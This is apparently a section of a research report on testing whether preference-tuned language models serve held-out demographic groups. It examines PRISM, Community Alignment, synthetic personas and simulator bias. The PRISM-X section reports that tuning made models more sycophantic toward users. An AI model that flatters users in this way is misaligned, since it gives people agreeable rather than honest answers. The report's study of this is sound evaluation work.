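National figures also hide the views of minorities, as Durmus and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose that in the country split 45/40/15, a religious minority makes up 10% of the population and 90% of its members choose C. A model that reproduces the national shares gets a perfect score for the country, but it gives members of this minority answer C only 15% of the time.

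Naming a country in the prompt can move a model's answers further from that country's survey responses. When Durmus and colleagues asked a model how someone from Russia would judge sex between unmarried adults, it assigned 74% probability to "morally unacceptable", which about 31% of Russians surveyed had chosen, and 0.5% to "morally acceptable", which 42% had chosen.

Researchers can use OpinionQA's individual records to regroup people and look for such minorities. GlobalOpinionQA has only national response shares, so they would have to return to the original surveys, where a sample of 1,000 people would include only about 100 members of a 10% minority.

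## PRISM and other conversation datasets as a source of held-out groups

PRISM is useful for held-out tests because it links every rating to a detailed profile of the person who gave it. Like other conversation datasets, it records which chatbot responses people preferred, which opinion surveys do not. However, participants in conversation datasets often wrote their own prompts, so the groups did not judge the same material, whereas surveys ask every group the same questions.

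### What PRISM contains

Kirk and colleagues collected PRISM in late 2023 through Prolific, a website where people take part in paid studies. Participants first completed a survey about their background, values and use of language models. They then held about six conversations: two on any subject, two on something important to them, and two on something people in their community or country disagree about. Up to four of the 21 models responded to the participant's opening prompt, and the participant rated each response on a slider scored from 1 to 100. The top-rated model then continued the conversation and offered two responses per turn.

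PRISM's UK and US samples roughly match census figures for age, ethnicity and gender. For the rest of the world, the researchers ran 33 national studies with quotas that gave each region a similar number of participants. All participants spoke English, and the sample is whiter, more Western and more educated than the world population. A held-out country in PRISM is therefore a group of English-speaking online workers, whose preferences may differ from those of most people there.

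PRISM contains scores, so researchers must convert them into preference pairs. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) compared every two responses within a turn and dropped ties. A turn with four responses gives up to six pairs, and a turn with two gives at most one. This produced 57,750 pairs from 1,394 people, about 41 per person.

These pairs contain less information than their number suggests, because the six pairs from an opening turn come from only four ratings and a one-point difference on the slider counts as a preference. Requiring a larger difference would remove some noise, but also more pairs from people who use only a small part of the slider than from others. If groups use the slider differently, this would change each group's share of the data.

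Most countries in PRISM have too few participants to hold out on their own. The UK and US studies were each meant to have at least 300 participants, which leaves roughly 900 people for the other 33 countries, or about 27 each. The table applies the earlier error formulas, with an accuracy of 70% and a correlation of 0.1 between judgments by the same person. The pair counts in the last two rows are based on 41 pairs per person.

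| Held-out group | People | Pairs | Effective judgments | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US census-matched sample | 230 | 9,541 | 1,890 | ±2.1 points |
| Average country outside the UK and US | 27 | about 1,100 | 220 | ±6.0 points |
| A religion with a dozen members | 12 | about 500 | 100 | ±9.0 points |

The true margins are probably wider, because overlapping pairs from the same turn are more correlated than separate judgments. In the earlier example, detecting a 5-point difference between two models on the same pairs required about 460 independent judgments, twice as many as the average country provides.

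Broader groups have more people but are less uniform. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) lists six age bands for PRISM and five categories of religious affiliation: Christian, Jewish, Muslim, none and "other". Hindus and Buddhists would presumably both count as "other", so to hold out either group, a researcher would have to use participants' own descriptions of their religion.

### Different prompts, different responses

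A model can do worse on a held-out PRISM group only because the group's prompts are different. Suppose it ranks 75% of response pairs correctly on everyday topics such as recipes and 60% on contested topics such as abortion, regardless of who is judging. If contested topics make up 30% of the training groups' pairs and 60% of the held-out group's, the model's accuracy is 70.5% for the training groups and 66% for the held-out group. The 4.5-point drop would look like a failure to serve the new group, even though the two populations have identical preferences.

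Topics differ somewhat between groups in PRISM. Kirk and colleagues used a clustering algorithm to sort 70% of the opening prompts into 22 topics, then tested whether gender, age, region of birth, ethnicity and religion predicted a participant's choice of topic. After controlling for conversation type, they found that 11% of the associations were significant at the 1% level, compared with about 1% expected by chance. For example, women and non-binary people discussed gender and LGBTQ+ issues more than men did, and Black participants discussed climate change less than white participants did.

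In PRISM, even people who wrote the same prompt saw different responses, because there are 5,985 ways to choose four models out of 21 and each model can write a different response every time. This variation should not favor any group on average in the opening turn. But two people almost never judged the same pair, so researchers cannot use PRISM to calculate a transfer baseline between groups or a noise floor from repeated judgments.

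Later turns also introduce bias, because both responses come from the model that the participant rated highest. If two groups favor different models at the start, their later pairs will contain different kinds of responses. A held-out test should therefore use only opening turns, or at least report them separately. Excluding PRISM's 19,161 later turns would remove only one pair per turn, while the 8,011 opening turns could supply up to about 48,000 pairs.

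PRISM can also make groups look more alike than they are, because its responses differ little in the values they express. Zhang and colleagues kept the PRISM prompts and responses but had a language model relabel the preferred response according to a chosen value, such as traditional over secular values. Models tuned on these labels learned almost nothing about that value, beating the original model only about half the time when the same language model judged their responses. When the researchers replaced the responses with ones written to represent diverse values, the tuned models' win rates rose to roughly 70–90%.

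### Separating prompts from preferences

The simplest partial remedy is to compare groups only on topics that both discussed, but this leaves little data for small groups. A country with 27 participants has about 155 opening prompts. If 70% of them fall into the 22 topics, each topic has about five prompts on average.

Reweighting uses all the pairs but gives more weight to topics that the held-out group discussed less than the training groups did. In the example above, everyday pairs would get a weight of $0.7/0.4 = 1.75$ and contested pairs a weight of $0.3/0.6 = 0.5$. The held-out group's accuracy then rises from 66% to 70.5%, which correctly shows no difference in preferences. Reweighting reduces precision, since 100 pairs with these weights carry about as much information as 73 equally weighted ones. It also cannot correct for differences within a topic. For example, under "climate change",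 one group may ask whether it is real and another how to insulate a house.

A better remedy is to have people from the training groups judge the held-out group's prompts and responses. Suppose a model gets these accuracies on pairs it was not trained on:

| Who wrote the prompts | Who judged the responses | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Training groups | Training groups | 70% |
| Held-out group | Training groups | 66% |
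| Held-out group | Held-out group | 62% |

The first drop of 4 points comes from the prompts and the responses to them, and the second comes from the difference in preferences. At PRISM's pay of £9 an hour and its average session of 70 minutes, 100 new raters would cost about £1,050 before fees. Their judgments may not be fully equivalent to those of the people who wrote the prompts, because someone who asked how to cope with a divorce has a stake in the answer that a hired rater lacks.

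### Groups and individuals

Even with identical prompts, a demographic group is only worth holding out if its members share something that sets them apart from other participants. PRISM provides some evidence that such groups exist. When Kirk and colleagues ranked the 21 models by participants' ratings, mistral-7b placed seven ranks higher among participants from Africa than overall, and llama-7b placed seven ranks lower among participants from Asia.

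But individuals varied a lot too. Random samples of 100 participants gave such noisy results that the top ten models were hard to tell apart, so some of the regional differences could be due to chance. Even people who wrote near-identical prompts rated the responses differently. In the US sample, the most widely preferred model had only a 45% chance of being a given person's favorite among the opening responses.

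These results show that both groups and individuals matter, but not how much of the variation each explains. Length, formatting and refusals together explained only 6% of the variation in scores, and Kirk and colleagues leave it to later work to separate the effects of the participant, the model and the conversation.

A held-out test may detect little if people differ much more within groups than between them. Suppose a model's accuracy has a standard deviation of 14 points between individuals in the same group and 3 points between groups. Groups would account for $9/(9+196) = 4\%$ of the variation between people. With 27 people per group, chance differences in who took part would shift a group's result by about 2.7 points, nearly as much as the real differences between groups. Holding out a country would be little different from holding out 27 random people. Running the same test on random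 groups of equal size would show whether this is the case.

### Training on a representative panel

Sana and colleagues changed how much each PRISM participant counted in training instead of holding out a group. They used sortition, which chooses members of a citizens' assembly by a lottery with demographic quotas. Their quotas matched US adults on seven characteristics, including religion, education and age. The largest panel that met the quotas had 145 people and supplied 5,737 pairs.

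They tuned one model on this panel alone. For another, they kept everyone's data but weighted each person by their chance of being drawn:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i \pi_i L_i$$

Here $L_i$ is the average DPO loss on person $i$'s pairs, $\pi_i$ is that person's probability of being on the panel, and $k$ is the panel size. This equals the average loss over all panels the lottery could draw. Two other models used ordinary DPO, one on all of PRISM and the other on the US census-matched sample.

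The test came from outside PRISM. About 1,000 US adults had earlier proposed and voted on rules for AI behavior, which became a list of 75 principles. Sana and colleagues had GPT-5.2 write 40 questions for each principle and rank the models' answers by how well they followed it. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, these were the results:

| Comparison | Win rate of the first model |
|---|---|
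| Weighted data vs. all of PRISM | 52.0% |
| Panel vs. all of PRISM | 61.8% |
| Panel vs. US census-matched sample | 57.6% |

Sana and colleagues conclude that demographic representativeness brought the models closer to the values of the US public. The small gain from weighting fits this conclusion, but the panel's much larger gain is harder to explain this way, because the weighted model minimizes the average loss over all possible panels. If representativeness were the main cause, the two models should have done about equally well.

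The panel differed in other ways. All the models trained for the same number of steps, which meant two passes over the full dataset but about 20 over the panel's pairs. Shortening the training for the panel and the US sample left the ranking unchanged and reduced the gaps slightly, but the panel model still made about 12 passes over its data. The researchers also trained on only one panel, so its result may reflect a lucky choice of members. Comparing the panel with random groups of 145 participants would help separate these explanations.

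Only 56 of the 145 panel members took part through the US study, yet this mostly foreign panel did better on American principles than an American sample. This may be because those principles depend little on nationality, or because the other differences in training mattered more.

This experiment held out no group. New people wrote the 75 principles, but all the training sets included US adults. A language model judged the answers instead of humans.

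### Probes and existing reward models

A group with little data may be able to use unlabeled pairs from other groups. Galatolo and Beloucif (2026) tested this on PRISM participants aged 18 to 24 from Africa in *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*. They used 500 labeled pairs from this group to train a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts which response is preferred from a language model's internal activations. They then used the probe to label about 27,000 PRISM pairs and tuned the model on those pairs. For comparison, they tuned the model directly on all the group's labeled pairs.

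They used the cosine similarity of text embeddings to measure how close the tuned models' responses were to ones the group had preferred. The probe method did better in six of eight combinations of model and tuning method, by 3% to 29%. It did slightly worse with DPO for both models. This similarity mostly reflects topic and style, so it is weak evidence that young Africans would prefer the responses.

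This group supplied the 500 labels, so it was not held out. The test used new samples from the same group. It would have been informative to also train a probe on 500 pairs from participants elsewhere. If that probe had done just as well, the group's own labels would have been unnecessary, and the result would have been evidence about a group absent from training.

Galatolo and Beloucif also found that activations for preferred and rejected PRISM responses were clearly separated in models that had only been pretrained, but much less so in aligned models. They suggest that this makes aligned models poor judges for populations outside the mainstream. That may be true, but the finding compares preferred and rejected responses within groups, so it doesn't show that preferences differ between groups.

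Elle compared seven existing reward models with PRISM participants in 60 overlapping demographic groups. It converted each model's rewards into response probabilities and measured how closely these matched people's choices, with 1 being a perfect match. For all participants together, scores ranged from 0.732 to 0.930 across the reward models. The choice of reward model affected the score more than the choice of group did.

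Elle did not train any models, so nothing was held out. PRISM also has only one annotator per prompt, so each group's score in the comparison must come from prompts its own members wrote. A low score could therefore reflect difficult topics or neglected preferences.

In the same work, Elle tried three ways of adding demographic information to the prompt, using survey questions from OpinionQA. None reliably brought the reward models closer to the group described, and most models did better without the description. Describing an absent group in the prompt may therefore not help, which is another reason for the wrong-name check discussed earlier.

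### Community Alignment

Zhang and colleagues created Community Alignment, a dataset that avoids several of PRISM's problems. Annotators chose the best of four responses, both to prompts that the researchers supplied and to prompts of their own. In the opening turn, three of the four responses came from a model told to represent diverse values. A "comparison" in this table is one turn in which a person judged a set of responses:

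| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Countries | 75 (by birth) | 5 |
| Comparisons | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Comparisons not in English | 1% | 66% |
| Median comparisons per annotator | 19 | 67 |
| People in demographically balanced samples | 473 (UK and US) | 2,215 (all five countries) |
| Annotators per prompt | 1 | At least 10 for 2,582 prompts |

The balanced samples average 443 people per country. If each person gave the median number of comparisons and each comparison counted as one pair, the margin of error for a held-out country would be about 1.4 points, compared with 6 points for an average PRISM country outside the UK and US. A leave-one-country-out test could then detect fairly small differences between training methods.

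The shared prompts are the more important advantage. Researchers could remove Brazilians' judgments and a set of shared prompts from the training data, then test the model on those prompts with judgments from both Brazilians and the other countries' annotators. Both groups would judge the same prompts and responses, so differences in the content could not explain a lower accuracy for Brazilians. Repeated judgments also let researchers estimate a noise floor for each country, calculate transfer baselines between countries, and compare differences between countries with differences between individuals. PRISM would need new ratings to support any of these analyses.

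Researchers would first have to check who judged each shared prompt. Ten annotators spread evenly over five countries would leave only two per country, too few to estimate a majority. If all ten came from one country, the prompt could be used to measure disagreement within that country but not to compare countries.

Community Alignment introduces language as a new confound. Holding out Brazil would remove most or all of the Portuguese from preference tuning, so a drop in accuracy could come from unfamiliar language as well as unfamiliar preferences. Translating everything into English would reduce the problem but might remove differences in tone that people care about. The dataset's varied responses also make disagreements more visible than they would be among a chatbot's ordinary answers. A drop measured on Community Alignment could therefore overstate what users would notice, while one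 measured on PRISM could understate it.

Five countries also allow only five tests, and none of them covers Africa or the Middle East. PRISM has participants from both regions, so the two datasets would work well together.

### PALMs and testing across datasets

Dey, Joshi and colleagues (2026) used both datasets in *PALMs*. They translated the non-English parts of Community Alignment into English and tuned a separate 8-billion-parameter Llama model for each of that dataset's five countries. Each training example included the annotator's demographic details and a rationale written by another language model, which explained the choice in terms of personality, culture, values, morality and beliefs about the world. The DPO loss excluded the words of the rationale. At test time, the tuned model wrote its own rationale before predicting a person's choice.

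On PRISM pairs, the Brazilian model correctly predicted 68.7% of Brazilians' choices, compared with 63.5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general model given the same demographic details. The Indian model reached 64.2%, compared with 59.3% for Gemini. Both models beat Gemini by about 5 points on people, prompts and responses from a different dataset, which is a harder test than a random split of the same data. However, if Brazil and India each had about 27 participants in PRISM, the margin of error on each accuracy would be about 6 points, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

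The test measured performance for new people from known countries, because each model had learned from its own country's annotators. It also doesn't show that the country mattered. Dey and colleagues tuned each model on a single country's data and had no model tuned on all five countries together for comparison. The Brazilian model might also have predicted Indians' choices as well as the Indian model did.

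Two additions would turn this setup into a leave-one-group-out test. The first is to score each country's model on the other countries' PRISM pairs, which requires no new training. If the models did no better on their own country than on the others, they would have learned preferences that the countries share. The second is to tune five more models, each on four countries, and test each on the country left out. Comparing these with models tuned on an equal amount of data from all five countries would show how much performance on a country drops when its data is left out of training.

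## Synthetic personas as held-out groups

The average country outside the UK and US has about 27 participants in PRISM, and two participants almost never judge the same responses. Synthetic personas avoid both problems, because a held-out group can have thousands of simulated members who all judge the same pairs of responses. Whether the results apply to a real population depends on how closely the personas' choices match those of real people.

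### How researchers build a persona test

1. Sample attributes such as age, income and religion, preferably from records of real people so that the combinations are realistic.
2. Turn the attributes into a written profile, usually with a language model, and discard profiles that contradict themselves.
3. Choose prompts and produce two responses to each.
4. Have a model adopt each profile and pick the response that this person would prefer.
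5. Hold out some of the personas, then train and score models as with human annotators.

*PERSONA* (Castricato, Lile and colleagues, 2024) built 1,586 US personas in roughly this way. It took attributes from individual records of the American Community Survey, a large US Census Bureau survey, and added personality traits. GPT-4 filtered out about 8.5% of the profiles as inconsistent and wrote the open-ended parts, such as a persona's lifestyle. The prompts were 3,868 PRISM questions on which people were likely to disagree. Each persona received a random selection, which removes the link in PRISM between who people are and what they ask about.

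In step 4, however, GPT-4 first answered each prompt without the profile and then rewrote its answer to suit the persona. The dataset always marks the rewrite as preferred. When GPT-4 played the persona and chose between the two answers, it picked the rewrite 96% of the time.

This shortcut is a problem for leave-one-group-out tests because the preferred response in every pair is a rewrite. A model that learned to recognize rewrites could order all the pairs correctly for any persona, including those absent from training. A better test would offer each persona two rewrites, one written for it and one for another persona, or have all personas judge the same two responses.

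Castricato and colleagues describe a split into 1,000 training and 568 test personas (together 18 fewer than the stated total). Both sets come from the same simulated population, so this split tests a model on new people from known groups. To test it on a new group, researchers would have to remove every persona with some characteristic, such as being over 65, from the training set.

PERSONA also includes a "leave one out analysis", which leaves out one attribute of a profile rather than a group from the training data. It measures how much adding the attribute changes GPT-4's judgments. No single attribute dominated, so a group defined by one attribute may differ little from the rest.

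*Whose Personae?* (2025) reviewed 63 studies that used synthetic personas. It found that 27 targeted an undifferentiated "general population" and only 22 explicitly discussed whether their personas were representative.

### New personas with old preferences

*PB-GRPO* (Wang, Yin et al., 2026), a study from Amazon and the University of Wisconsin, trained a 7-billion-parameter model in conversations with simulated users. Claude Sonnet 4 expanded short character descriptions into 128 training personas, each with a preference hidden from the model during training. One persona is a design student whose father keeps comparing her with a successful cousin. She wants someone to listen and will withdraw if the model gives advice.

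There are 32 types of hidden preference, with four personas for each. Personas of the same type want the same thing but talk differently and are in different situations. Claude Sonnet 4 also played the users and scored each conversation from 0 to 1.

The training method is a variant of Group Relative Policy Optimization, which is unrelated to GR-DPO. The model holds several conversations with the same persona, and the algorithm compares each score $r$ with their average $\mu$:

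$$\text{advantage} = \frac{r - \mu}{\sigma_k + \epsilon}$$

The standard method estimates the spread of scores from these few conversations alone, whereas this variant uses $\sigma_k$, the spread for all personas of preference type $k$. The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. On 100 unseen personas, 63.8% of conversations scored above 0.70 with the variant, compared with 54.6% with the standard method.

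The paper doesn't specify whether the unseen personas had new preference types. If they came from the same 32 types, the test might have included a nurse in a dispute with her manager who also wants someone to listen. The model would then have had to recognize a familiar wish in a new person, which is useful but much easier than serving someone whose wish never occurred in training.

The training personas would already allow a real test on new groups. Researchers could train on 28 types (112 personas), test on the 16 personas from the other four types, and repeat this eight times so that each type is held out once.

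### What simulated groups can settle

Simulation is well suited to checking whether an algorithm behaves as its mathematics predicts. In the earlier example with training groups at 90% and 60%, robust training should help a held-out group that picks the first response less than 68% of the time and harm a group that picks it more often. Researchers can't choose these rates for real people, but they can set a simulated group's rate to 95%, 80%, 65% and so on, collect thousands of votes at each, and see where the advantage of robust training changes sign.

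A random number generator is often better for this purpose than a role-playing model, which may not choose a response 60% of the time when told to. With a generator, researchers know the true preferences, so they can calculate the noise floor exactly. They can also change one thing at a time, such as by shrinking a minority from 20% of the data to 1% without changing its preferences. The GPT-4 annotators in the MaxMin-RLHF experiments served a similar purpose.

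A failure in such a test is more informative than a success. If GR-DPO cannot protect a group in a simulation that satisfies all its assumptions, there is little reason to expect it to work with people. A success shows that the method can work, but real groups may have preferences that overlap more, vary more within the group, or differ on other topics. Researchers have to compare role-played groups with real ones directly to find out whether they are similar.

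### PRISM-X: 530 people and their simulated twins

The most detailed comparison so far is by Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*. They invited PRISM participants back two years later, and 530 people from 52 countries took part. Each person talked with four models without knowing which was which:

- an 8-billion-parameter Llama model
- the same model after DPO on everyone's PRISM data
- a version that also learned a separate setting for each participant
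- a Llama model whose prompt described the participant

After seeing one response from each model, participants chose the personalized version 31.8% of the time, the pooled DPO model 28.5%, the original 22.0% and the prompted model 17.7%. After full conversations, they rated the personalized version 5.8 points above the original on a 100-point scale and the pooled model 4.3 points above it. Pooled training therefore produced most of the gain. Longer answers account for part of the gain, and tuning also made the models more sycophantic. Every participant had contributed training data, so this was not a held-out test. The personalized model has a generic setting for users absent from training, but the experiment didn't test it.

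Kirk, Liu and colleagues then had GPT-4o play each participant, using the person's demographics, values and wishes for how AI should behave. In one version, GPT-4o read the participant's actual conversations and ranked the four models. In the other, it held its own conversations before ranking them. They compared these rankings with the participants' own in 1,855 trials. The ceiling was how well participants' ratings agreed with their own rankings in the same trial.

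| | Simulated, same conversations | Simulated, own conversations | People's self-consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same favorite among four models | 40.1% | 32.3% | 68.8% |
| Two models in the same order | about 61% | about 56% | about 79% |

The second row converts the paper's rank correlations of 0.22, 0.11 and 0.57. Random guessing would score 25% on the first row and 50% on the second. Always guessing the personalized model might have matched the second simulation's 32.3%, since people chose that model in 31.8% of opening turns.

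The simulations were much better at predicting overall popularity. Their estimates for the four models correlated with the human ones at 0.99 and 0.98, although four models is a small sample for a correlation. The version with its own conversations reproduced the human ranking, while the more accurate version swapped the top two models.

Position bias helps explain how a simulation can be right on average and wrong about individuals. When GPT-4o held its own conversations, it ranked the model in the first position best 44.9% of the time and the one in the last position 7.2% of the time. People ranked the model in each position best between 23% and 29% of the time. The order was random, so the bias largely cancelled out in the averages but still distorted many individual rankings. If researchers always listed the same model first, the bias would not cancel out.

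The simulated users also talked differently. They chose general debates such as universal basic income, while only humans brought up abortion, the Israeli–Palestinian conflict or UK immigration. The simulated conversations varied far less from user to user. On 10-point scales, simulated users scored 3.6 for repeating their own profile and 3.4 for flattering or agreeing with the model, while people scored 1.4 and 1.2. Flattery made the model more sycophantic in its next turn when it came from a human, but less sycophantic when it came from a simulated user.

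PRISM-X suggests that personas can sometimes rank training methods for a whole population. A leave-one-group-out test is harder because the personas must get the differences between groups right. As Kirk, Liu and colleagues point out, GPT-4o with a written profile is a fairly simple simulator, and later ones may do better.

### Predicting one person's judgments

A profile may contain too little information about a person's preferences. *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) instead gave models up to eight of a person's earlier judgments. Its 32 trained annotators judged 4,200 pairs of responses for helpfulness or harmlessness and could also answer "neutral". Some prompts included the annotator's spoken reasons or a record of mouse and keyboard activity.

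The accuracies look reasonable until one compares them with simpler predictions. These figures, in percent, cover items on which at least two of three annotators agreed:

| Prediction | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| PersonaJudge, average of all versions | 49.0 | 52.7 |
| The person's own most frequent answer | 50.2 | 46.4 |
| The most frequent answer overall | 45.1 | 34.3 |
| The majority answer for each item | 79.8 | 76.7 |

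Always predicting a person's most frequent answer, without reading the responses, did about as well as PersonaJudge. Neither difference was statistically significant. The last row is too high as a benchmark because each person's own vote counts toward the majority, but it shows how much annotators agreed.

PersonaJudge learned some information about individuals, since using a person's own examples instead of other people's raised accuracy by 2.8 points for harmlessness and 4.4 for helpfulness. The best of the 64 setups, with eight examples and spoken reasons, reached 58.1% and 55.8% on all test items. With that many setups, some of its lead is probably luck.

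Without examples, the models answered "neutral" on about 1% to 2% of harmlessness pairs, while people did on 44%. Personas that must choose one response would therefore produce preferences where people have none. Accuracy was also lower for annotators who often disagreed with the majority. If the same holds for groups, simulation would be least reliable for the held-out groups with the most unusual preferences.

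### Groups that are too uniform

Even when a simulated group has the right average, its members may be too similar. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) compared written answers from 3,200 people with those of four models from 2023 prompted with 16 identities. The models' answers varied less than people's on nearly every measure. The researchers sorted the answers into five categories, and 100 GPT-4 answers to a question tended to cover only three. Raising the randomness setting didn't fix this, and at the highest level GPT-4 produced nonsense.

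They also asked people outside some groups to answer as if they were members. For several identities, including non-binary people and people with impaired vision, the models' answers were often closer to these imitations than to what members wrote. This is probably because web text seldom identifies its author's background, so much of what a model learns about a group comes from what others write about it. They found no such effect in annotation tasks such as rating toxicity, which are closer to judging preference pairs.

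For PERSONA's human check, Castricato and colleagues asked 80 people to imitate 20 personas and found substantial agreement with GPT-4. These people did not belong to the groups they imitated, so the check shows that GPT-4 imitates a persona much as an outsider would.

Simulated survey answers also vary too little. In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 play 7,530 respondents to a US election survey, 30 times each. The average ratings of political and social groups were close to the real ones, but the gap between people's feelings toward their own party and the other party had a standard deviation of 16.1 points in the simulation and 31.4 in the survey. A researcher who used the simulated answers to choose a sample size for studying this gap would recruit 16 people when 129 were needed. Of the relationships between respondents'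 traits and their ratings estimated from the simulated answers, 48% differed significantly from those estimated from the human answers.

Too little variation could also distort a test of GR-DPO. Suppose personas for the 60% group in the earlier example pick the first response 85% of the time. Robust training then yields 85% instead of 60%, and pooled training yields 87.5% instead of 75%. For a held-out group at 20%, the advantage of robust training shrinks from 0.33 to 0.14, only because the personas agree too much.

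Newer models still have this problem. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) found that instruction-tuned models' answers varied less than people's, while models without such tuning gave many invalid answers. According to *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026), answers from GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash depend too heavily on the attributes in the profile. More reasoning doesn't reliably help. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) tested models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 and found that high reasoning effort improved the overall scores of three models and lowered those of three others. *Beyond Averages* (2026) found that asking for explicit reasoning narrowed the range of answers, although detailed, structured personas brought the answers closer to people's.

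*Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?* (Shor, Kennedy and Austin, 2026) compared 18 models with a large US election survey and found that results were weak for subgroups and that prompt wording strongly affected the results. The best evidence of improvement comes from tuning on real survey answers, as in the SubPOP experiments.

### More judgments, same bias

Besides sampling error, simulated judgments have simulator bias, which comes from systematic differences between the model's choices and people's. If a group's true accuracy is $A$ and the simulation is off by $b$ on average, the expected squared error with $n$ independent judgments is approximately

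$$b^2 + \frac{A(1-A)}{n}$$

Only the second term shrinks with more judgments. Suppose the true accuracy is 70% and the bias is 8 points. With 100 simulated judgments, the typical error is about 9 points, and with 10,000 it is still 8. The 95% confidence interval then extends less than 1 point on either side of an estimate that is 8 points off. About 33 independent human judgments would be as accurate. Bisbee and colleagues collected 3.6 million simulated ratings, but this did not bring the answers closer to those of real respondents.

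A bias of this size is realistic, at least in surveys. FlowingData's *real polling asks real people unlike synthetic sampling* (2025) quotes a comparison by the polling company Verasight, which found an average error of about 8 points for demographic subgroups. The error reached 15 points for Black respondents on disapproval of Donald Trump and 30 for Pacific Islanders. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has an interest in this result, and some of the error for the smallest groups could come from small human samples. These errors are still worrying for held-out tests because researchers are most tempted to simulate the groups that are hardest to recruit.

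The bias cancels out when researchers compare two training methods if it affects both equally, but not if the simulated judges favor something that one method produces more of, such as responses that mention the user's background.

The bias can change over time, too. Bisbee and colleagues ran the same prompt in April and July 2023 and got noticeably different answers because OpenAI had updated the model in between. Researchers who plan to return to a persona test should therefore use a fixed model version or save the original judgments.

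### One model as annotator and judge

In the Amazon study, Claude Sonnet 4 writes the personas, plays the users and scores the conversations. In PERSONA, GPT-4 writes and judges the responses. Castricato and colleagues chose this deliberately, so that the test would use the same preferences as the training data. That is reasonable for testing an algorithm, but it inflates the score as an estimate of how well the model serves people.

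Suppose a simulator agrees with a group's real members on 80% of pairs, and a tuned model learns to reproduce the simulator's choices perfectly. The tuned model scores 100% when the same simulator judges it but 80% when the group's members do, because it has also learned the simulator's mistakes.

A different model as judge avoids rewarding these particular mistakes, but its score isn't necessarily accurate either. If the second model also agrees with people on 80% of pairs and its errors are independent, the tuned model scores

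$$0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 68\%$$

which is too low. In practice, models learn from similar text and probably share many errors, so the score would lie somewhere between 68% and 100%. Strong agreement between models, which Castricato and colleagues found, is therefore weak evidence that either model is right.

### Calibrating simulated labels with human data

A mixed design uses a small human sample to correct a large simulated one. The simplest kind corrects the test result. Let $s$ be 1 if the tuned model orders a pair as the simulated person did and 0 otherwise, and let $h$ be the same for a real person. Researchers collect simulated judgments on $N$ pairs and both kinds on $n$ pairs, and compute

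$$\hat A = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} (h_j - s_j)$$

The second term estimates and removes the simulator's bias, provided that the people are a random sample of the group and both sets of pairs come from the same source. This helps only if the simulator agrees closely with people. At an accuracy of 70%, the variance of a human judgment is 0.21. With very many simulated judgments, the variance per human judgment becomes roughly the rate at which people and the simulator disagree. At 90% agreement, it falls to about 0.10, which is equivalent to doubling the number of human judgments. At 80% agreement, it is about 0.20, so there is almost no gain.

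At the 61% agreement from PRISM-X, the variance would rise to about 0.39, and researchers would do better to ignore the simulation. Giving the simulated judgments less weight would avoid this loss, but at 61% they would still add almost nothing.

Other designs adjust the personas. *Population-Aligned Persona Generation for LLM-based Social Simulation* (2025) describes a method that resamples a large pool of profiles to bring the personas' questionnaire answers closer to human data. This cut the mismatch by nearly half compared with existing persona collections, and the improvement carried over to questionnaires not used for the matching. The method cannot match personas to a group that has no human answers.

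Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025) used simulated ratings as extra training data in *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*. They first checked how well four models could rate texts in the role of annotators with various backgrounds. The table shows the average error, in rating points, for the best of these models and for always guessing the average rating. Ratings run from 1 to 5, except for safety ratings, which run from 1 to 3.

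| Task | Persona ratings (Llama-3.3-70B) | Always guessing the average |
|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness | 0.778 | 0.815 |
| Politeness | 0.933 | 0.846 |
| Safety of chatbot conversations | 0.488 | 0.829 |
| Doctors' communication | 1.015 | 0.873 |
| Toxicity | 0.927 | 1.045 |

Llama beat the simple guess on three of the five tasks. The other three models beat it in only one of 15 cases.

Xu and colleagues then trained a network that predicts each annotator's rating and sends its input to different subnetworks depending on the annotator's demographics. They tried three ways of combining the data: training on simulated ratings first and human ones afterwards, mixing them equally, and mixing them with weights. The weight of a simulated rating was

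$$w = \frac{A}{T \cdot P}$$

where $A$ is higher if simulated ratings for the persona's demographic groups are close to human ones, $T$ is the error for people with a similar combination of traits, and $P$ is the share of such people in the data. The formula therefore favors personas that are accurate and rare.

Mixing in simulated ratings helped most with offensiveness and safety, where annotators disagreed a lot. It made little difference for politeness and didn't help with doctors' communication, where ratings depend heavily on personal experience. Randomly chosen personas helped more than carefully selected ones. The test texts were new, but most of the annotators also appeared in the training data, so the experiment tested known groups.

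The weights are least reliable for the rarest types of annotator, where they matter most. All else being equal, a type with 1% of the data gets ten times the weight of one with 10%, but researchers have only a tenth as many human ratings to check its simulated ratings against. They cannot calculate the weights at all for a group absent from the data.

Researchers could use a small human sample from the absent group for calibration, but only to correct the test result. If they also used it to improve the training labels, the group would no longer be held out. Alternatively, they could learn the correction from groups with human data and apply it to the absent one. To check whether this works, they could hide each known group's human judgments in turn, correct its simulated judgments using the correction learned from the other groups, and compare the result with the hidden judgments.
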